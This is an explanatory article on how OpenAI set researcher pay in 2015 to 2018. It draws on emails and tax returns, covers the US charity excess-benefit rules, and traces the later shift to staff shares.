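Musk probably did a good deal to make Sutskever want to come, while Brockman and Altman did much of the work of getting him to commit. When Musk offered to call any other waverers "personally too", he implied that he had already spoken to Sutskever. His name was also an attraction. Altman, who had little reason by then to flatter him, said in 2023 that Musk had been a "talent magnet" in the early days, according to Mollman (2023), in *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever once wrote to Musk that it helped to have "the most overwhelmingly competent person in the world" on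 their side.

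## How was pay set, and was it too high for a charity?

Altman proposed a competitive salary plus shares in YC's startups when he outlined the laboratory to Musk in June 2015. The shares would let researchers become rich in a way that was "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some conflicts of interest. In November, Musk objected that combining YC stock with a salary from a non-profit "muddies the alignment of incentives", and he suggested an ordinary company alongside the charity. Altman and Brockman kept the YC shares. The emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, are the main evidence of how OpenAI set its pay.

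### The first offers

The offer letters Brockman sent in November 2015 promised salaries of $175,000. A separate letter gave each recruit 0.25 percent of every YC "batch", a group of startups that YC funds together, for as long as the recruit was there. Formally, the stake was payment for advising YC. Musk approved the template but wanted the default to be a cash bonus, which staff could convert into stock in YC or possibly SpaceX. In his draft of the launch announcement, he admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer".

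On launch day, when Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers, he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI chose $100,000. The next day it raised the founding team's salaries to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

The 2016 tax return fits this account. Schulman's base pay was $275,000, and Cheung's $297,917 is thirteen months' pay at the same rate. Kingma, another founding member, received only $172,917, and the emails don't explain why.

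### Brockman's memo and Musk's reply

On February 21, 2016, Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman about the first full-time offers since the launch. He said he wasn't yet comfortable making these decisions alone. New staff were getting a $175,000 salary plus a $125,000 annual bonus, which they could take in cash or in YC or SpaceX stock. The bonus depended on a performance review and could range from zero to well over the standard amount. Brockman wanted to keep salaries mostly flat and use the bonus to reward the best work.

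Brockman listed three "special cases" without giving their terms: himself, Sutskever and "Trevor", presumably Trevor Blackwell, another member of the founding group. Brockman's own 2016 salary was $175,000, no more than the original standard offer, while Sutskever's was $900,000.

According to the memo, nobody could sell the YC stock for about eight years, so OpenAI valued it by taking 20 percent off its eventual value for each year of waiting. Compounded over eight years, that leaves about 17 percent. A $125,000 bonus taken as stock, which came to 0.12 percent of YC, would therefore eventually be worth about $750,000 if OpenAI's assumptions held. Brockman admitted that the larger figure sounded more impressive and was hard to pin down. By the same conversion, the founding team's 0.25 percent was worth about $260,000 at the time, nearly as much as their salaries.

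Brockman doubted that flat pay would work for the candidates he most wanted, and he asked whether a signing bonus might help. Even OpenAI's interns, at $9,000 a month, earned less than they could at Google or Facebook. (Three months at that rate is $27,000, so summer interns may account for some of the many low earners in the 2016 return.)

Musk answered that night that OpenAI had to do whatever was necessary to hire the best people. Otherwise, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind." He told Brockman, "Let's go higher," and said it was fine if OpenAI later had to revisit what existing staff earned. Brockman replied within minutes that he would work out the specifics with Altman. Musk pushed for higher pay in general, but the emails don't show him choosing the amount for any individual.

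### Ian Goodfellow's bonus

Goodfellow was about to interview when Brockman wrote the memo. Brockman called him one of the two best scientists in the field outside OpenAI, and expected Google to fight for him. Goodfellow was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google. OpenAI planned to offer him the founding team's terms, a $275,000 salary plus YC stock, which would have been much less than his Google pay.

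He joined in March, and the tax return shows a bonus of $600,000, exactly the value of one year's Google stock. His base pay of $208,243 is about nine months' pay at $275,000 a year, which fits a start at the end of March and suggests that he did get the founders' salary. The $600,000 was probably a signing bonus to replace the stock he was giving up. Brockman had raised the idea of such a bonus only weeks earlier. But no published email or contract shows how OpenAI chose the figure, and it could have reached such a round number in other ways.

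With the bonus, Goodfellow's first twelve months at OpenAI would have been worth $875,000, not counting any YC stock, compared with $765,000 at Google. After that, he faced a large pay cut unless OpenAI paid him another bonus.

### What other companies were paying

Brockman gave figures for several other researchers, including Andrew Tulloch, a Facebook employee who was close to accepting an offer but worried about the pay cut.

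| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere | OpenAI's standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Schulman | DeepMind: $250,000 in total, perhaps $300,000 after negotiation | $275,000 plus YC stock |
| Goodfellow | Google: $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock | $275,000 plus YC stock |
| Tulloch | Facebook: $800,000, much of it in stock | $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus |
| Zaremba | Facebook: about $1.25 million, offered verbally | $275,000 plus YC stock |

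Brockman also wrote that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock. His figures are second-hand, but he was writing privately to the people who would have to approve the money, long before any lawsuit. They show that OpenAI's flat rate was competitive for Schulman and very low for Zaremba, whose salary was less than a quarter of Facebook's offer.

Zaremba told WIRED in April 2016 that companies had offered him two or three times his market value as OpenAI was coming together. He called the sums "borderline crazy" and said they put him off because they seemed partly meant to stop OpenAI from existing. Two years later, Brown's *Elon Musk-Linked OpenAI is Paying Researchers Huge Money to Save Humanity* wrongly attributed the "borderline crazy" offer to OpenAI. OpenAI's rivals made those offers, and OpenAI did not match them.

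### The legal limit on a charity's pay

US law sets no dollar limit on what a charity can pay. Section 4958 of the tax code instead penalises "excess benefits", where a charity gives an insider more than their work is worth. According to the IRS's manual for examiners, *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, the insider owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and a further 200 percent if they don't correct it in time. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can owe 10 percent, up to $20,000 for each transaction.

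If reasonable pay for Sutskever's work had been at most $1.5 million, for example, the excess would have been about $400,000. He would have had to repay that and also pay about $100,000 in tax.

An insider is anyone in a position to exercise substantial influence over the charity. Voting board members and chief executives qualify automatically. Others may qualify depending on facts such as whether they founded the charity or run a large part of its work. Sutskever, a founder who directed the research, very likely qualified once he started the job. Goodfellow and Abbeel probably didn't, in which case section 4958 did not limit their pay.

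The law exempts fixed payments under a person's first written contract if that person was not already an insider when they signed it. The exemption might have covered Sutskever's salary and signing bonus, but OpenAI did not report any payments under it.

A charity can pay insiders no more than reasonable compensation, which the IRS defines as what similar enterprises, "whether taxable or tax-exempt", would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. A charity may therefore compare its pay with that of commercial firms. Treasury regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) list the kinds of evidence a board can use, including independent salary surveys and "actual written offers from similar institutions" competing for the same person. A written offer from Google could count under this heading, but a verbal one like Facebook's to Zaremba could not.

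People could disagree about which institutions count as similar. The regulations include examples of boards that compared their executives' pay with pay at hospitals or universities of a similar size, and Google was much larger than a charity with 52 employees. But OpenAI was hiring people away from Google to do much the same research. Since Google had reportedly offered Sutskever about three times what OpenAI paid him in 2016, the IRS would have struggled to show that his pay was unreasonable.

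### What OpenAI told the IRS

In its return for 2016, reproduced by Siviq, OpenAI wrote that its top manager's pay was determined "by the board using comparability data," and it gave the same explanation for its other officers and key employees. That second group should include Sutskever, because OpenAI's total for the pay of its directors, officers and key employees only adds up if he is counted. OpenAI also reported that it had not engaged in any excess benefit transaction that year.

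On Schedule J, the part of the return about pay practices, OpenAI ticked boxes for using a compensation committee and the returns of other organisations to set pay. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule J (Form 990)* (2024) limits these boxes to the pay of the top management official. OpenAI named Chris Clark, its part-time chief operating officer, as its principal officer, so the boxes probably refer to his $40,942 and not to Sutskever's package.

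If board members with no conflict of interest approve pay in advance, rely on suitable comparisons and record their reasons, the IRS must presume that the pay is reasonable unless it finds good evidence against it. OpenAI answered "no" to a question about this procedure on the same schedule. But the question applies only to payments under the first-contract exemption, and OpenAI had just answered that it made none. The "no" therefore doesn't mean that the board skipped the procedure. Even if it had, the Code of Federal Regulations doesn't allow anyone to infer from this that the pay was excessive.

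However, OpenAI didn't state in its declarations which comparisons the board used for Sutskever's pay. Other charities' returns would have been little help, since few charities employed researchers like him. Brockman's memo contains market data that a board could have relied on. Musk and Altman, two of the five voting directors, received it, but the published emails don't include a board decision on anyone's pay.

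### The arguments over the pay

Pay can be legal and still be a poor use of a charity's money. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, raised an early doubt about OpenAI's pay in 2016. He told WIRED that OpenAI was a non-profit but had very close links with YC, and that "people are paid as if they are working in the industry." LeCun was competing with OpenAI for researchers, and his laboratory had offered Zaremba far more than OpenAI did. Even so, he described what made people uneasy, which was that OpenAI had a charity's tax advantages but paid some of its staff like a technology company.

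The 2018 New York Times article reprinted by The Independent reported that universities and governments also needed AI experts, to teach students and to work on public problems, but could never match private salaries. Abbeel had taken leave from a public university to join OpenAI. A charity that says it works for all of humanity arguably has more reason than Google to worry about drawing experts away from public institutions.

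OpenAI was too small to have much effect on pay across the field. It had 52 employees in 2016, while the Canadian laboratory Element AI estimated in 2018 that 22,000 people worldwide had the skills for serious AI research. OpenAI probably had more effect on the pay of a few well-known researchers, at least for a while, because rival companies raised their offers to Zaremba and others in response to its attempts to hire them.

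The main defence is that OpenAI paid less than its competitors. This was clearly true of Sutskever and Zaremba, but not of Schulman, judging by DeepMind's offer, or of Goodfellow in his first year. A charity also can't give staff shares in itself, so any comparison with Google has to include the stock that Google's researchers received. The YC shares given to OpenAI's staff partly made up for the lack of OpenAI stock, and they came from YC rather than the donors.

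Chris Nicholson, the head of the AI startup Skymind, gave the Times another reason to pay one person so much: an employer who hires a star also gets the people and publicity the star attracts. This reason applies well to Sutskever, since OpenAI had no reputation of its own when it hired him.

Musk probably gave most of the money in 2016, and he wanted the salaries to be higher ("Let's go higher"), so it is difficult to argue that OpenAI spent his gifts on pay against his wishes. His support for higher pay doesn't fully address the public's interest, because donors to a charity can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and other taxpayers bear part of the cost.

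The pay looks defensible for a laboratory trying to compete with Google, though someone who thinks a charity should not have entered that competition could reasonably disagree.

### Did the money keep people?

Two of the three researchers who received bonuses in 2016 had left by the end of 2017. Goodfellow received a $600,000 bonus but returned to Google in early 2017, after 11 months. Abbeel left in 2017 with two other researchers to found a robotics startup, Embodied Intelligence, but later came back as a part-time adviser. Sutskever stayed, though his pay fell to $175,000 in 2018.

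Karpathy, for whom the 2016 list shows no bonus, also left in 2017, to run AI at Tesla, so Musk was taking a researcher from a charity that he funded and helped to govern. Kingma stayed longer. Brockman still described him as an OpenAI researcher on January 31, 2018, and Kingma's pay that year was 29 percent lower than in 2017, which would fit a departure partway through the year.

In the same January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." OpenAI (2024) published it in a December 2024 statement about Musk's lawsuit. Brockman may have meant candidates who turned OpenAI down as well as employees who left, since he went on to discuss recruiting. He was also defending his record to an unhappy donor, so he had a reason to say that money was almost the only problem. Abbeel left to start a company and Karpathy left to lead a larger project,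 so pay was probably not their only reason.

### From salaries to shares

By then OpenAI's leaders were trying to create a company with its own shares. Pay came up repeatedly in their 2017 negotiations with Musk. Shivon Zilis, Musk's adviser, reported that Brockman thought Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google. The founders also worried that Musk's plan set aside too few shares for employees. In September, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions.

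Computing was the larger need. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's stock of graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, from 600 to 5,000. He estimated that this would take up to $12 million in purchases and $5 to $6 million in running costs over the next year, more than OpenAI spent on its staff in 2017. He believed less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough to build human-level AI.

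Planned hiring would also have strained OpenAI's donations. In January 2018 Brockman hoped to have 900 people by the end of 2020. Even at the 2018 average of about $136,000 per employee, a staff that size would have cost more than $120 million a year, nearly as much as all the gifts OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020. Brockman told Musk that there was some appetite for donations but a "very large appetite for investments".

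In March 2018 Altman was considering a deal in which corporate investors could earn up to 50 times their money. A year later OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, controlled by the charity, which could give investors and staff a return up to a fixed limit. OpenAI could then raise far more money for computing and offer recruits such a return, which its pay in 2016 had not included.

Sutskever testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). That is about 2,500 times his taxable pay for 2016 to 2018. Brockman, who had accepted an ordinary salary in 2016, testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Neither man could have counted on this when he joined, because OpenAI was then a charity with no shares. But the complaint that OpenAI made a few people rich applies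 much more strongly to the company's shares than to the salaries that donors paid for.

Ordinary employees have benefited as well. Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million in stock-based pay in 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History* excerpts the Journal's calculation that this was more than seven times what Google disclosed for 2003, before it went public. The OpenAI average was also about four-fifths of Sutskever's $1.9 million pay, which made news in 2018.
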